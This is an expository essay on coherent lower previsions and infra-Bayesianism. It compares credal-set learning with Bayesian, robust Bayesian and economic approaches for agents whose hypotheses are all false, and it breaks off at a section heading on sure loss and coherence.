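# What coherent lower previsions offer alignment theories of non-realizable agents

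## Hypothesis classes, non-realizability and sets of probabilities

Coherent lower previsions are a mathematical model of belief for someone who has no good reason to name a single probability. An ordinary probability fixes one fair price for a bet, whereas a lower prevision fixes only the highest price at which the person will surely buy it. These prices are coherent if they lead to no sure loss and each is as high as the others imply. The statistician Peter Walley gave the theory its standard form in 1991. Since 2020, a few researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend, have built a theory of learning and choice on very similar objects. This theory, called infra-Bayesianism, is mainly the work of Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel. It concerns an agent whose world matches none of the agent's hypotheses. Alignment theorists call this situation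 non-realizable and expect any agent that acts in the real world to be in it.

### Agents, environments and regret

Reinforcement learning studies agents that learn by acting. At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation, and some observations are worth more than others. The history is the record of actions and observations so far. An environment is a rule that takes the history and the latest action and returns a probability for each possible next observation. A policy is the agent's rule, which takes the history and returns an action or a probability for each action. The policy and the environment together determine the probability of every history, which is the product of their probabilities for each action and observation in it.

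*An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* (Gelb, 2025) gives the example of a bird in front of three levers, each of which releases a serving of seeds with a fixed probability that the bird cannot see. Suppose the best lever pays out 80% of the time and the bird settles on one that pays out 50% of the time. The bird then gets an average of 0.3 fewer servings per step than it would from the best lever. Its regret is how far its total reward falls below that of a stated benchmark, here a bird that knows each lever's probability. If regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, the average shortfall per step goes to zero, and the bird has in effect learned.

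Some environments rule this out. In another of Gelb's examples, borrowed from the AI theorist Marcus Hutter, a first step to the left leads to heaven for ever and a first step to the right leads to hell for ever. A second environment reverses the directions. An agent that does not know which environment it is in can find out only by taking the first step, which it cannot undo. Theorists call the irreversible bad outcome a trap, and a guarantee of low regret has to exclude traps somehow.

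The bird starts with a hypothesis class, the set of descriptions of the environment that it can consider. If it is a Bayesian, it also has a prior, which gives each hypothesis a weight. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) uses the "no free lunch" theorems of learning theory to explain why no class can cover everything. The problem is realizable if the true environment is exactly one of the hypotheses. A prior that gives the true environment some weight, however small, has a "grain of truth", a phrase from Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer's 1993 work on repeated games. If the weight is zero, the prior is misspecified. A grain of truth is enough for a Bayesian agent's predictions to converge to the true probabilities along the course of action it actually follows. Without one, convergence is no longer guaranteed, and the agent's beliefs may swing back and forth forever.

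### Why an embedded agent is non-realizable

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, who is part of the world she is trying to change. Alexei can hold the whole game in his head because he is outside it and larger than it. Emmy can't fit an exact model of her world in her head, because it would have to include an exact model of Emmy, with that same model inside her.

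Computational limits also put the world outside a learner's hypothesis class. A learner has to work with all of its hypotheses, so it needs more computing power than any one of them, as Kosoy (2017) observes in *Forecasting using incomplete models*. The world contains the learner, so it needs at least as much computing power as the learner does, and therefore more than any hypothesis. The problem remains even with unlimited computing power. Hutter's idealised agent AIXI is a Bayesian over every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, but AIXI's own behaviour cannot be approximated this way. A world that contains a second AIXI therefore lies outside the first one's hypothesis class, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out. The problem also arises with a single agent. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*,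 Wyeth and Hutter (2025) studied a version of AIXI that models its own actions with the same tools as its observations, and this agent's choices come from a process outside its class.

Another difficulty has nothing to do with size. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a map of a road that is still under construction. The builders will look at the map and then build the road differently, so no map of it can be correct, however skilled the map-maker.

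The non-realizable cases that worry alignment theorists mostly involve an agent modeling itself or other agents at least as powerful as it is. An agent that rewrites itself or builds a successor needs a model of itself to judge whether the new version will keep its goals. Two agents of equal power cannot normally each hold an exact model of the other. Predictors are an extreme case, and the standard example is Newcomb's problem. The predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box if it foresees that the agent will take only that box, and leaves the box empty if it foresees that the agent will also take a second box containing a thousand dollars. If the predictor has a perfect model of the agent, the agent cannot have a perfect model of the predictor, because that model would have to contain a perfect model of the agent itself.

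The impossibility is less strict than it sounds, because embedded agents with unlimited computing power can be realizable in principle. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that may consult the same device. Where a definite answer would produce a contradiction, the oracle answers at random. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, proved that a Bayesian agent with such an oracle belongs to its own hypothesis class, so equally powerful agents can all give each other some weight. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) goes further, with strategies that a computer can approximate in the limit. In any computable game among several such players, the probability that each is playing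 close to a best response tends to 1. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy objected that the agents must agree beforehand on the type of oracle and prior. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of the approach but consider the agents' unbounded computing power a serious limitation, and the argument from limited computation does still stand.

A reader of Gelb's essay also attacked that argument, using two functions on networks. One gives the size of the largest group of points that are all connected to each other, and the other gives the size of the largest group with no connections between them. No known fast algorithm computes either function. Yet a learner can find out which of the two it faces with a single query about a network of *n* points that are all connected, because the first function gives *n* and the second gives 1. The learner can therefore identify the right function without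 having a fast way to compute it. Kosoy replied that such cases are contrived, and that no class which people could write down and a machine could feasibly learn will contain an exact description of the universe. This is a judgement of plausibility, not a theorem, but it seems very likely to be right.

Demski and Garrabrant add a subtler qualification. A small agent might know the exact laws of physics and the starting state of the universe but be unable to work out what follows from them. In one sense it has the right hypothesis, but it cannot use that hypothesis in Bayes' rule unless it can calculate the probability the hypothesis gives to the latest observation.

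### Credal sets and lower expectations

An agent in this position may still know a good deal about its world. A single probability distribution represents such partial knowledge poorly because it assigns a number to every event, including those the agent knows too little about. A credal set is a closed convex set of distributions that together represent one state of belief. Convex means that the set contains every weighted average of any two of its members. With two outcomes, a distribution can be described by one number between 0 and 1, and a credal set by an interval. Kosoy's example on AXRP is the interval from 0.3 to 0.45.

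Let this be the chance that a bent coin lands heads, and take a gamble, which in this literature means any bounded payoff that depends on an uncertain state. This one pays 10 dollars on heads and nothing on tails. Its expected payoff is 3 dollars at one end of the interval and 4.50 at the other. The smaller figure is its lower expectation:

*lower expectation of f = the minimum, over all p in the credal set, of the expected payoff of f under p*

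This lower expectation, read as a buying price, is the lower prevision from the opening paragraph. The opposite gamble, 10 dollars on tails, has a lower expectation of 5.50 dollars. Anyone who holds both gambles receives 10 dollars for certain, yet the two prices add up to 8.50 dollars. The difference of 1.50 dollars is the width of the probability interval times the stake. With a single probability, the two prices would add up to 10 dollars.

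Economists call this kind of uncertainty Knightian, after Frank Knight. It differs from holding a single probability with low confidence. Someone who thinks every value between 0.3 and 0.45 is equally likely can average them to get 0.375, and will buy or sell the bet on heads at 3.75. Their low confidence means only that new data would easily shift that number. A credal set has no weights over its members, so they can't be averaged in this way.

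Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin illustrated the limits of a single probability with three tennis matches, an example retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* on imprecise belief. In the first match you know that the players are evenly matched, in the second you have never heard of either player, and in the third you know that one is far better but not which. A single probability that the first server wins would be 0.5 in all three. Credal sets distinguish the first match (the point 0.5) from the second (the whole interval from 0 to 1), but they represent the third poorly. "Close to 0 or close to 1" is not a convex set, and adding the averages needed to make it convex gives nearly the whole interval again.

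The distinction also matters for what people choose. Daniel Ellsberg's urn, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability fits both preferences, since the first implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies the reverse. If the chance of blue can instead be anything from 0 to 2/3, one-dollar bets have lower expectations of 1/3 for red, 0 for blue, 2/3 for "blue or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow", which matches both preferences. Some later experiments found this pattern of preferences to be less common than textbooks suggest.

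### Hypotheses about part of the world

In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis is a credal set rather than a single probability distribution. The usual illustration is an endless sequence of bits in which every other bit is 0. The hypothesis is the set of all distributions that give probability 1 to zeros in those positions. It doesn't restrict the remaining bits, which may come from a process that no computer could reproduce. An agent can hold many such sets, give each a prior weight, and learn which ones fit.

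Kosoy argues against averaging over the set and being an ordinary Bayesian, because the average is again a single distribution, with definite predictions for the free bits. Any average that the agent can compute therefore commits it to believing, with probability one, that the world is computationally simple, which is probably false.

In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) studied whether Solomonoff induction, the idealised Bayesian predictor that mixes all programs and gives short ones more weight, can learn such a pattern. They used sequences in which each even bit copies the odd bit before it and the odd bits are arbitrary. On some of these sequences, the standard predictor's probability for the correct even bit never converges to 1. The standard version loses probability because some programs stop producing output. Rescaling the probabilities to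 sum to 1 at every step lets the predictor learn the pattern, along with any other computable rule that fixes some of the bits exactly.

Kosoy's 2017 paper proves a more general result. Given a countable list of convex sets of distributions, there is a forecaster whose predictions converge, with probability 1, to every set on the list that contains the true process. This holds even if an adversary chooses everything the set leaves open in response to the forecasts. Kosoy calls this setting "partially realizable". The proof treats forecasts as prices in a betting market. Each set has gamblers who would profit if it contained the truth and the prices strayed from it, and the forecaster chooses prices at which the gamblers as a group make no net profit. No gambler can then win without limit, so the prices must converge to every set that contains the truth. The sets need not describe exact patterns.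 For example, one requires only that each of three possible readings has probability at least 0.1, which covers any process seen through a sensor that gives a random reading 30% of the time. The theorem describes behavior in the limit, and the paper does not address how much computation the forecaster needs.

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) has since narrowed the gap from the Bayesian side. For any computable partial model, it constructs a complete hypothesis that uses the model's predictions where they exist and the Bayesian predictor's everywhere else. With a reflective oracle, this hybrid is in the predictor's own class, so the predictor can never do much worse than the hybrid. The same method covers intervals. If the true chance of the next bit always lies between two computable bounds, the predictions almost surely approach that range. An idealised Bayesian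 can therefore learn partial regularities without credal sets, so the need for them must come from agents' limited computing power or from the problem of how to act.

To guide action, an imprecise hypothesis must specify a set of allowed outcome distributions for each action or policy. In Gelb's example of the difference this can make, a predictor has two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer, and asks Bob one of them. Bob can decline or bet, winning 1.10 dollars if he is right and losing 1 dollar if he is wrong. He is a Bayesian who assumes that his answers have no bearing on the truth, so he expects a profit and bets. But the predictor has foreseen both of Bob's answers and asks a question he will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob wins only if he would be right on both, which happens one time in four, so his expected result is 0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.475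 dollars a round. Ingrid's hypothesis is a credal set that leaves the predictor's choice of question open. Betting has a negative lower expectation for her and declining has a value of zero, so she declines. A Bayesian who suspected a link between his answers and the question would also decline, so Bob's mistake lies in his hypotheses, not in Bayes' rule.

### Two literatures

John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that some probabilities have no exact value and that many of these cannot even be ranked. From the 1970s the philosopher Isaac Levi defended sets of probabilities, which he named "credal sets", as the proper response to thin evidence. Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) brought this work together with results by Bruno de Finetti, Peter Williams and others, and is largely why the term "imprecise probability" became popular. In economics, Itzhak Gilboa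 and David Schmeidler used axioms about preference to derive the maxmin rule in 1989. This rule picks the action with the best worst-case expected payoff over a set of probabilities. The robust Bayesians, a school of statisticians, used sets of priors more modestly, to check how far a conclusion moves when the prior changes.

Infra-Bayesianism appeared in August 2020 as a series of online posts signed Diffractor (Appel) and Vanessa (Kosoy), beginning with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. Appel wrote the posts and filled out the proofs, but almost all of the ideas and theorems came from Kosoy. Kosoy told AXRP that the theory builds on imprecise probability, a subject Kosoy had only vaguely heard of and read little about when the idea came.

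The authors claim to have added extra data and a link to reinforcement learning. In their view, a set of distributions holds too little information for an agent that must update and still keep to its original plan, so they attach to each distribution a scale factor and a constant that stores expected payoff from branches already ruled out. Kosoy called the link to reinforcement learning the main novelty, but worst-case planning over sets of environments was not new. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026), which presents the first small working agent of this type, traces such planning to papers on robust decision processes from 2005. The claim of novelty, if it holds, therefore applies only to learning, in which an agent begins with many imprecise hypotheses and comes to do as well as if it had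 known from the start which one was true.

Both claims raise questions that the older literature can help answer. What can an ordinary Bayesian still guarantee when every hypothesis is false? Are the new objects more than coherent lower previsions in another notation? When is it sensible to plan for the worst case? Does an agent that updates a set of distributions end up with vaguer beliefs than it started with? Can it keep to its plan after an observation, and what must it give up to do so? When a theorem guarantees low regret, what is the regret measured against, and how much data and computation does the guarantee require?

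## Bayesian and robust Bayesian learning when no hypothesis is true

A Bayesian agent whose prior has a grain of truth enjoys a strong guarantee, which David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. Let *P* be the agent's overall forecast, meaning the average of its hypotheses weighted by the prior, and let *Q* be the true process. The theorem's main condition is absolute continuity: every event with probability zero under *P* also has probability zero under *Q*. In other words, the agent rules out nothing that can happen. Now let both forecasts take account of the first *n* observations, and define

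*gap after n observations = the largest difference, over all future events, between the probabilities that P and Q give*

The theorem states that the gap goes to zero with probability 1 under *Q*. This is usually called merging of opinions, because *Q* can also be the forecast of a second person who sees the same data.

QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* gives the proof, which tracks the ratio of *Q*'s probability for the data so far to *P*'s. Under *P*, the expected next value of this ratio equals its present value, and absolute continuity makes the ratio converge to a finite limit. The gap equals the distance between the ratio and its limit expected under *P*, given the data so far, divided by twice the ratio. That expected distance shrinks to zero, while under *Q* the ratio tends to a positive limit. A grain of truth guarantees absolute continuity because, if the true hypothesis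 has positive prior weight *w*, *P* gives every event at least *w* times its true probability, so any event with positive probability under *Q* also has positive probability under *P*.

The condition can fail even when the truth is among the agent's hypotheses. Suppose a coin lands heads 65% of the time and an agent spreads a smooth prior over every possible bias. The prior includes the true bias but gives no single bias positive weight. The event "the share of heads tends to 0.65" therefore has true probability one and prior probability zero, and the gap stays at 1 however many flips the agent sees. The agent's forecast for the next flip still converges to 0.65, by the law of large numbers. *Compatible Measures and Merging* gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a weaker kind of merging that concerns only the near future, which is all an agent needs for most purposes. With a continuous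 range of hypotheses, this weaker merging depends on the prior's weight near the truth, since the truth itself has none.

### The closest hypothesis

If the truth is nowhere near the hypotheses, the posterior (the agent's weights after it has seen the data) has to go somewhere else. Where it goes depends on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly a hypothesis predicts:

*divergence of hypothesis θ from the truth = the expected value, under the true process, of log(true probability of the observation / θ's probability of it)*

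*Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) gives a small example. A coin lands heads with probability 0.6. An agent thinks the probability is either 0.9 or 0.4 and gives each hypothesis a weight of one half. At each flip, the agent can bet on heads, bet on tails or stay out, and a bet wins or loses one dollar.

With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.311 for the 0.9 hypothesis and 0.081 for the 0.4 hypothesis. Each flip multiplies the odds between them by the ratio of the outcome's probabilities under the two hypotheses, so the log odds move by an average of 0.230 per flip in favour of 0.4. After 100 flips with 60 heads, the odds for 0.4 are about ten billion to one. The agent is now sure that tails is the better bet and expects to win 20 cents a flip. Instead, it loses 20 cents a flip on average and would do so forever, although it could have avoided the loss by not betting.

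Berk (1966) proved the general result in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*. Under his conditions, the posterior concentrates on the asymptotic carrier, his name for the set of hypotheses with the smallest divergence among those the prior supports. If that set contains only one hypothesis, the posterior converges to it, but if it contains several, the posterior may never converge. Suppose the coin is fair and the agent starts with even odds between two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 1/4 and that it is 3/4. Each head multiplies the odds for 3/4 by three and each tail divides them by three, so the odds depend only on the number of heads minus the number of tails. This difference is a random walk, which goes arbitrarily far in both directions. With ten more heads than tails, the agent is 59,049 to 1 in favour of 3/4, and at some later time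 it will be as sure of 1/4.

Berk assumed that the observations are independent draws from one distribution and placed fairly strong restrictions on the hypotheses. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, kept the independent draws but allowed far richer hypothesis classes. Their theorem's two main conditions are that the prior gives enough weight to the neighbourhood of the closest hypothesis, and that the class is simple enough for a limited number of convex sets to cover it. The closest hypothesis can be good enough. In one of their applications, a learner who wrongly assumes that errors follow a normal distribution still recovers the true curve relating two variables.

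An agent that acts in a changing world doesn't see independent draws. In *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, Shalizi (2009) replaced the independence assumption with a weaker one. It considers the log ratio of the probability a hypothesis gives the data to the data's true probability. For each hypothesis, this log ratio divided by the number of observations must converge to a limit, which is minus the hypothesis's divergence rate. Under further assumptions, a hypothesis's posterior density then shrinks exponentially, at a rate equal to the difference between its divergence rate and the lowest one available. Shalizi found these results through an analogy with natural selection, treating hypotheses as competing replicators whose fitness is how well they predict.

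His main example is a process that produces runs of 1s whose length is always even, separated by runs of 0s of any length. The hypotheses are Markov chains, which predict the next symbol from a fixed number of earlier ones. All are false, because no fixed number of symbols is always enough to tell whether the number of 1s so far in the current run is odd or even. But chains with longer memories can approximate the process as closely as one likes, and with a suitable prior the agent's next-step predictions converge to the true probabilities. More generally, the squared Hellinger distance between the predicted and true next-step probabilities ends up no larger than the lowest divergence rate from the truth of any hypothesis in the class, so a non-realizable Bayesian predicts well if some hypotheses are nearly right.

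The further assumptions stop the prior from favouring hypotheses that fit well for a while and then fail, such as "the data so far will repeat forever", which fits any record perfectly until the next observation. Whether a prior avoids this problem depends on the true process, so an agent that doesn't know its environment can't check it in advance. Shalizi could not find a condition on the prior alone that would guarantee convergence.

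### Laplace's rule on two sequences

Laplace's rule of succession is what Bayes' rule gives for a coin of unknown bias when every bias is equally likely beforehand. After *h* heads in *n* flips, the probability of heads on the next flip is

*(h + 1) / (n + 2)*

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* applies the rule to two sequences that no biased coin describes. In the first, heads and tails alternate. The rule gives exactly 1/2 after an even number of flips, and after an odd number *n* it differs from 1/2 by 1/(2(*n* + 2)), which soon becomes negligible. The learner thus converges to a bias of 1/2, its closest hypothesis. But someone who noticed the alternation could win every bet against the learner, because it has no hypothesis in which a flip depends on the previous one.

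The second sequence has one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each block twice as long as the one before. At the end of each block, the rule favours the outcome that has just ended and that will not occur at all in the next block:

| Flips so far | Heads | Tails | Probability given to the outcome absent from the next block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.60 |
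| 7 | 5 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 15 | 5 | 10 | 0.65 |
| 31 | 21 | 10 | 0.67 |
| 63 | 21 | 42 | 0.66 |

After 31 flips, for example, the rule keeps favouring heads until 11 tails in a row have come up. It then gives 1/2 for the next flip and favours tails for the remaining 20 flips of the block. Its probability of tails reaches about 2/3 by the end of the block, and it is wrong again when the next block starts. The stretch of wrong predictions lasts roughly a third of every block, so its length doubles each time.

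Berk's theorem doesn't apply here because there is no closest bias. The share of heads swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever, so the average log-probability of the data doesn't converge under any bias except exactly 1/2, and Shalizi's weaker assumption also fails. The learner still grows more confident. After 1,023 flips, its posterior is centred on a bias of 1/3, with a standard deviation of about 0.015. After the next 1,024 flips, all heads, it is centred on 2/3, with a smaller standard deviation.

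### When the posterior misses the best hypothesis

A Bayesian may take a very long time to find the best hypothesis, even when the data are independent and one hypothesis is clearly best. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, produced this failure with an ordinary regression. They toss a fair coin for each data point. On heads, *x* is a random number between −1 and 1, and *y* is normal noise with mean zero. On tails, *x* and *y* are both exactly zero. The learner fits polynomials of degree up to 50 and wrongly assumes that the noise has the same variance everywhere, although there is no noise at (0, 0).

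The best hypothesis is the flat line *y* = 0, with a noise variance half that of the noisy points. It has the smallest divergence from the truth and the smallest squared error, and it belongs to the simplest model, to which the prior gives substantial weight. Yet as data come in, the posterior weight shifts to increasingly complicated curves, which predict badly. This happens even though the points at zero lie exactly on the correct line, so one would expect them only to help.

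Averaging causes the trouble, because Bayes' rule favors hypotheses whose combined forecast gives the data a high probability. When many wiggly curves agree near zero and disagree elsewhere, their combined forecast is narrow at zero and wide elsewhere. The data have the same pattern, which no single curve with constant noise can match. The combination therefore assigns the data a higher probability than the best single hypothesis does, but its average curve is worse at predicting *y*.

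In their main experiments, Grünwald and van Ommen used independent random inputs instead of powers of *x*. Standard Bayes eventually recovered with 50 inputs, but needed far more data to recover with 100. When the noise really was constant, the extra inputs made no difference. The pattern suggests that standard Bayes would never recover with unlimited inputs. Nobody had proved this for the regression, but Grünwald and John Langford had earlier proved such a failure for an artificial classification problem. These results don't contradict Kleijn and van der Vaart's theorem, which requires much stronger conditions than would be needed if the model were correct. Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose a nasty example and that they don't yet know how often real data behave like this.

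Their repair is to temper the posterior, which means raising the likelihood (the probability a hypothesis gives to the data) to a power η:

*posterior weight of θ is proportional to (prior weight of θ) × (likelihood of θ)^η*

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the agent never learns. Their SafeBayes method tries a grid of values from 1 downwards and picks one by how well it would have predicted the data, one point at a time. In the polynomial example with 100 points, it chose about 0.4, and its predictions were close to the best possible. It needed about twice as much data as with a correct model, which is reasonable when half the points are identical. Choosing η by Bayesian methods did not work.

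Tempering also helps with the less serious problem of miscalibrated intervals. If the model is wrong, the posterior's 95% intervals don't contain the closest parameter value 95% of the time, even with plenty of data. A power below 1 widens them, but as Jewson (2026) explains in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, one power can't in general correct the intervals of all parameters at once. Jewson also reviews methods that replace the log-likelihood with another measure of error. This changes which parameter value counts as best, usually to one that a few outliers can't move much.

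These improvements help a statistician who wants the best member of a simple model, but they help the agent with the coin much less. Setting η = 0.4 reduces its odds for the false hypothesis after 100 flips from about ten billion to one to about ten thousand to one, and the agent still bets on tails.

### Sets of priors

The sets of priors that robust Bayesians use address a different weakness, the arbitrariness of any single prior. A popular choice is the ε-contamination class, which goes back to Peter Huber's work on robust estimation in 1964. It contains every prior of the form

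*(1 − ε) × base prior + ε × any distribution at all*

The analyst trusts the base prior except for a fraction ε that could be anywhere. Updating each prior in the class by Bayes' rule gives a range of posterior probabilities for any set *A* of hypotheses. To find the lower end, put the contaminating part where it does most harm to *A*, on the hypothesis outside *A* that fits the data best. This gives

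*lower probability of A given the data = (1 − ε)a / [(1 − ε)(a + b) + εm]*

Here *a* is the total likelihood of the hypotheses in *A*, weighted by the base prior; *b* is the same total for the hypotheses outside *A*; and *m* is the largest likelihood of any hypothesis outside *A*.

In Lanzani's coin example, let ε be 0.1 and let *A* be the hypothesis that heads has a chance of 0.4. Before any flips, the probability of *A* ranges from 0.45 to 0.55. After six heads and four tails, the likelihood of *A* is 0.4⁶ × 0.6⁴ = 0.000531, and the likelihood of the rival hypothesis, that heads has a chance of 0.9, is 0.9⁶ × 0.1⁴ = 0.0000531. The formula gives *A* a lower probability of 0.89. Its upper probability, found by putting the contaminating part on *A* itself, is 0.92. The interval has shrunk from 0.10 to about 0.03, so the choice of prior hardly matters any more.

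Such good behaviour depends on how small the problem is. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2013) summarises theorems that show the opposite for continuous quantities. Suppose the analyst fixes only finitely many features of the prior, such as how certain averages of the unknown distribution are distributed, and then receives very precise measurements. Some priors with those features give posterior answers near one end of the possible range, and others give answers near the opposite end. Arbitrarily small changes to the prior and the hypotheses can move the answer this far.

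The reason is that any precise reading has a tiny probability under every hypothesis. A change too small to notice beforehand can make the reading impossible under all hypotheses except those with an extreme value of the quantity of interest. Once the reading arrives, the posterior falls entirely on those hypotheses. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013) notes that conclusions remain robust if the number of possible outcomes is finite or if the set of priors has finitely many dimensions. The coin meets both conditions.

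The result is about worst cases, in which someone tailors the change to the exact data. Conditioning only on the data having landed near the observed values, one of the methods Jewson reviews, can make such tailoring harder. Still, Owhadi and colleagues seem right that, in general, the more strongly a procedure responds to data, the more it can suffer from small errors in the model. A very broad set of priors over continuous hypotheses may therefore leave an agent with no usable conclusion.

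### Imprecise priors and imprecise hypotheses

Non-realizability is a problem for every set of priors, not only the brittle ones. Even the well-behaved set in the coin example has this problem, because each prior in it treats every hypothesis as an exact description of the coin.

The posterior odds between two hypotheses are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The prior odds are fixed, while the likelihood ratio grows exponentially with the data. If a prior in the set puts the odds at a million to one against the 0.4 hypothesis, 60 heads in 100 flips change them to almost ten thousand to one in favour. In the contamination class with ε = 0.1, the lower probability of the 0.4 hypothesis is by then within about one part in eight billion of certainty. Although the set of priors was meant to express caution, every posterior puts almost all its probability on a false hypothesis.

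More generally, under Berk's conditions, every prior that gives any positive weight near the closest hypotheses converges there. For the whole set to converge together, its priors must share a positive lower bound on that weight. The contamination class has such a bound because every prior in it includes at least the fraction 1 − ε of the base prior. Without one, the set can be so wide that the agent never learns anything. A set of priors over precise hypotheses can therefore represent doubt about which hypothesis is true, but not doubt about whether any of them is.

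The alternative is to put the imprecision into the hypotheses. Under a single imprecise hypothesis, for example, the chance of heads at every flip lies somewhere between 0.4 and 0.9 and may change from one flip to the next. Before the first flip, this gives the same range of chances for heads as the set of all priors over 0.4 and 0.9. The two differ once data arrive, because under every prior in the set the coin has one fixed bias, either 0.4 or 0.9, and the flips will reveal which. The imprecise hypothesis doesn't require this, so a coin with a 0.6 chance of heads satisfies it. A long run of flips from this coin gives the agent no reason to abandon the hypothesis or to believe anything false.

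The hypothesis also leads to better betting decisions. The lower expectation is −0.2 dollars for a bet on heads and −0.8 for a bet on tails, so an agent that judges bets by their worst case declines both and stops losing money. It also misses out on the 20 cents a flip that betting on heads would earn on average. If the agent also considers a narrower true hypothesis, the interval from 0.55 to 0.65, and comes to rely on it, the lower expectation of a bet on heads rises to 10 cents and the agent takes the bet. Such an agent learns by finding the most informative true hypothesis, whereas a Bayesian looks for the least false one.

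The block sequence also has a true imprecise hypothesis. Blocks begin at flips 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so one can predict that every flip whose number is not a power of two repeats the flip before it, and leave the others open. This rule predicts 1,013 of the first 1,023 flips. A Bayesian who thought of the pattern could treat the open flips as fair coin flips and predict nearly as well, much as Kusum's hybrid hypotheses do.

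Imprecise hypotheses may all be false too. If a coin's chance of heads is 0.3, an agent whose only hypothesis is that the chance lies between 0.4 and 0.9 is again non-realizable. The hypothesis that allows everything is always true but useless. Imprecision makes it much easier to include a true hypothesis, because each hypothesis needs to be right only about the part of the world it describes.

### What economists guarantee

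Economists have also been looking for ways to act on models that one knows to be wrong. They distinguish structured models, which someone has built for a reason, from unstructured ones, which are merely nearby distributions that a structured model might be missing. The terms come from Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent's *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification* (2020). Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, turn the distinction into a rule for choosing. In its simplest form, the rule is

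*value of an action = the minimum, over all distributions p, of [expected utility under p + λ × divergence of p from the nearest structured model]*

The agent considers every distribution but penalizes those far from its structured models, with λ setting the size of the penalty. When λ is small, the penalty is light and the agent is more fearful of misspecification. As λ goes to infinity, only the structured models count, and the rule becomes maxmin over them. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call this limiting agent "misspecification neutral" because it guards against not knowing which of its models is right but ignores the possibility that none is.

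Suppose the agent's models now give the coin a 0.2 and a 0.4 chance of heads, while the true chance is still 0.6. Under maxmin, a bet on tails has a worst-case expected value of +0.2, so the agent bets and loses an average of 20 cents a flip. With λ = 1, the same bet is valued at −0.27, and the agent declines it. With λ = 10, the value is +0.15, and the agent bets. The agent starts betting when λ rises above about 2.5.

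The paper derives its rule from axioms about preference, so an agent whose choices satisfy those axioms behaves as if it followed the rule for some penalty. The axioms do not guarantee how much the agent will earn. They also leave the size of λ, on which the result of the coin example depended, to the agent's own attitude.

Lanzani lets experience set the size of the fear. The agent updates its weights on the structured models by Bayes' rule and values each action by the average of the penalised worst cases around them. Its level of concern, the reciprocal of λ, depends on how well the models have explained the data:

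*concern after t observations = log(likelihood of the best unstructured model / likelihood of the best structured model) / (c × t)*

where *c* is a constant. If a structured model is true, the concern fades to zero. In Lanzani's original example, with models 0.9 and 0.4, it tends to 0.081/*c*, the divergence of the closest hypothesis divided by *c*. The agent gives up betting on tails once its concern exceeds 0.405, so any *c* below 0.2 rescues it.

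Lanzani proves that this rule can be both safe and consistent. Safe means that the long-run average payoff falls at most slightly below what the agent could guarantee against every possible outcome (zero for the coin). Consistent means that if some structured model is true or very nearly true, the average payoff comes close to the best possible. An ordinary Bayesian fails to be safe, as the coin shows, and permanent maxmin over the structured models fails to be consistent. Rules whose concern grows much faster or much more slowly than this one's lack at least one of the two properties in some decision problems.

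The guarantee has limits for an agent in an unknown world. No single value of *c* works for every decision problem. The same structured model must fit best whichever action the agent takes, which excludes problems like the bird's levers, where the agent learns only about the lever it pulls. Each action must also produce outcomes from a fixed distribution, so the guarantee doesn't cover a predictor that adapts to the agent. The agent's behaviour also may never settle down. A central bank might follow a cautious policy that its models explain well, become less worried that the models are wrong, try an aggressive policy that they explain badly, and then return to the cautious one.

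Lanzani's agent also expresses its doubts with a single number, so it can learn how badly its best model fits overall, but not that the model is reliable about some observations and worthless about others. An imprecise hypothesis can represent that difference.

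## Coherent lower previsions and their relation to infradistributions

Walley's theory of imprecise belief starts from the prices a person would pay for gambles and derives sets of probabilities from rules about how those prices must fit together. The lower prevision of a gamble *f*, written *P(f)*, is the person's supremum buying price. They will pay any amount below *P(f)*, but the theory leaves open whether they would pay *P(f)* itself. The upper prevision is the infimum selling price, so they will sell *f* for any amount above it. Selling *f* for 10 euros has the same effect on a person's wealth as buying −*f* for −10 euros, so the upper prevision of *f* equals −*P*(−*f*), and a theory of buying prices covers both. Walley also assumes that twice the payoff is worth twice as much to the person, which is reasonable for money if the stakes are small.

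### Sure loss, coherence and natural extension

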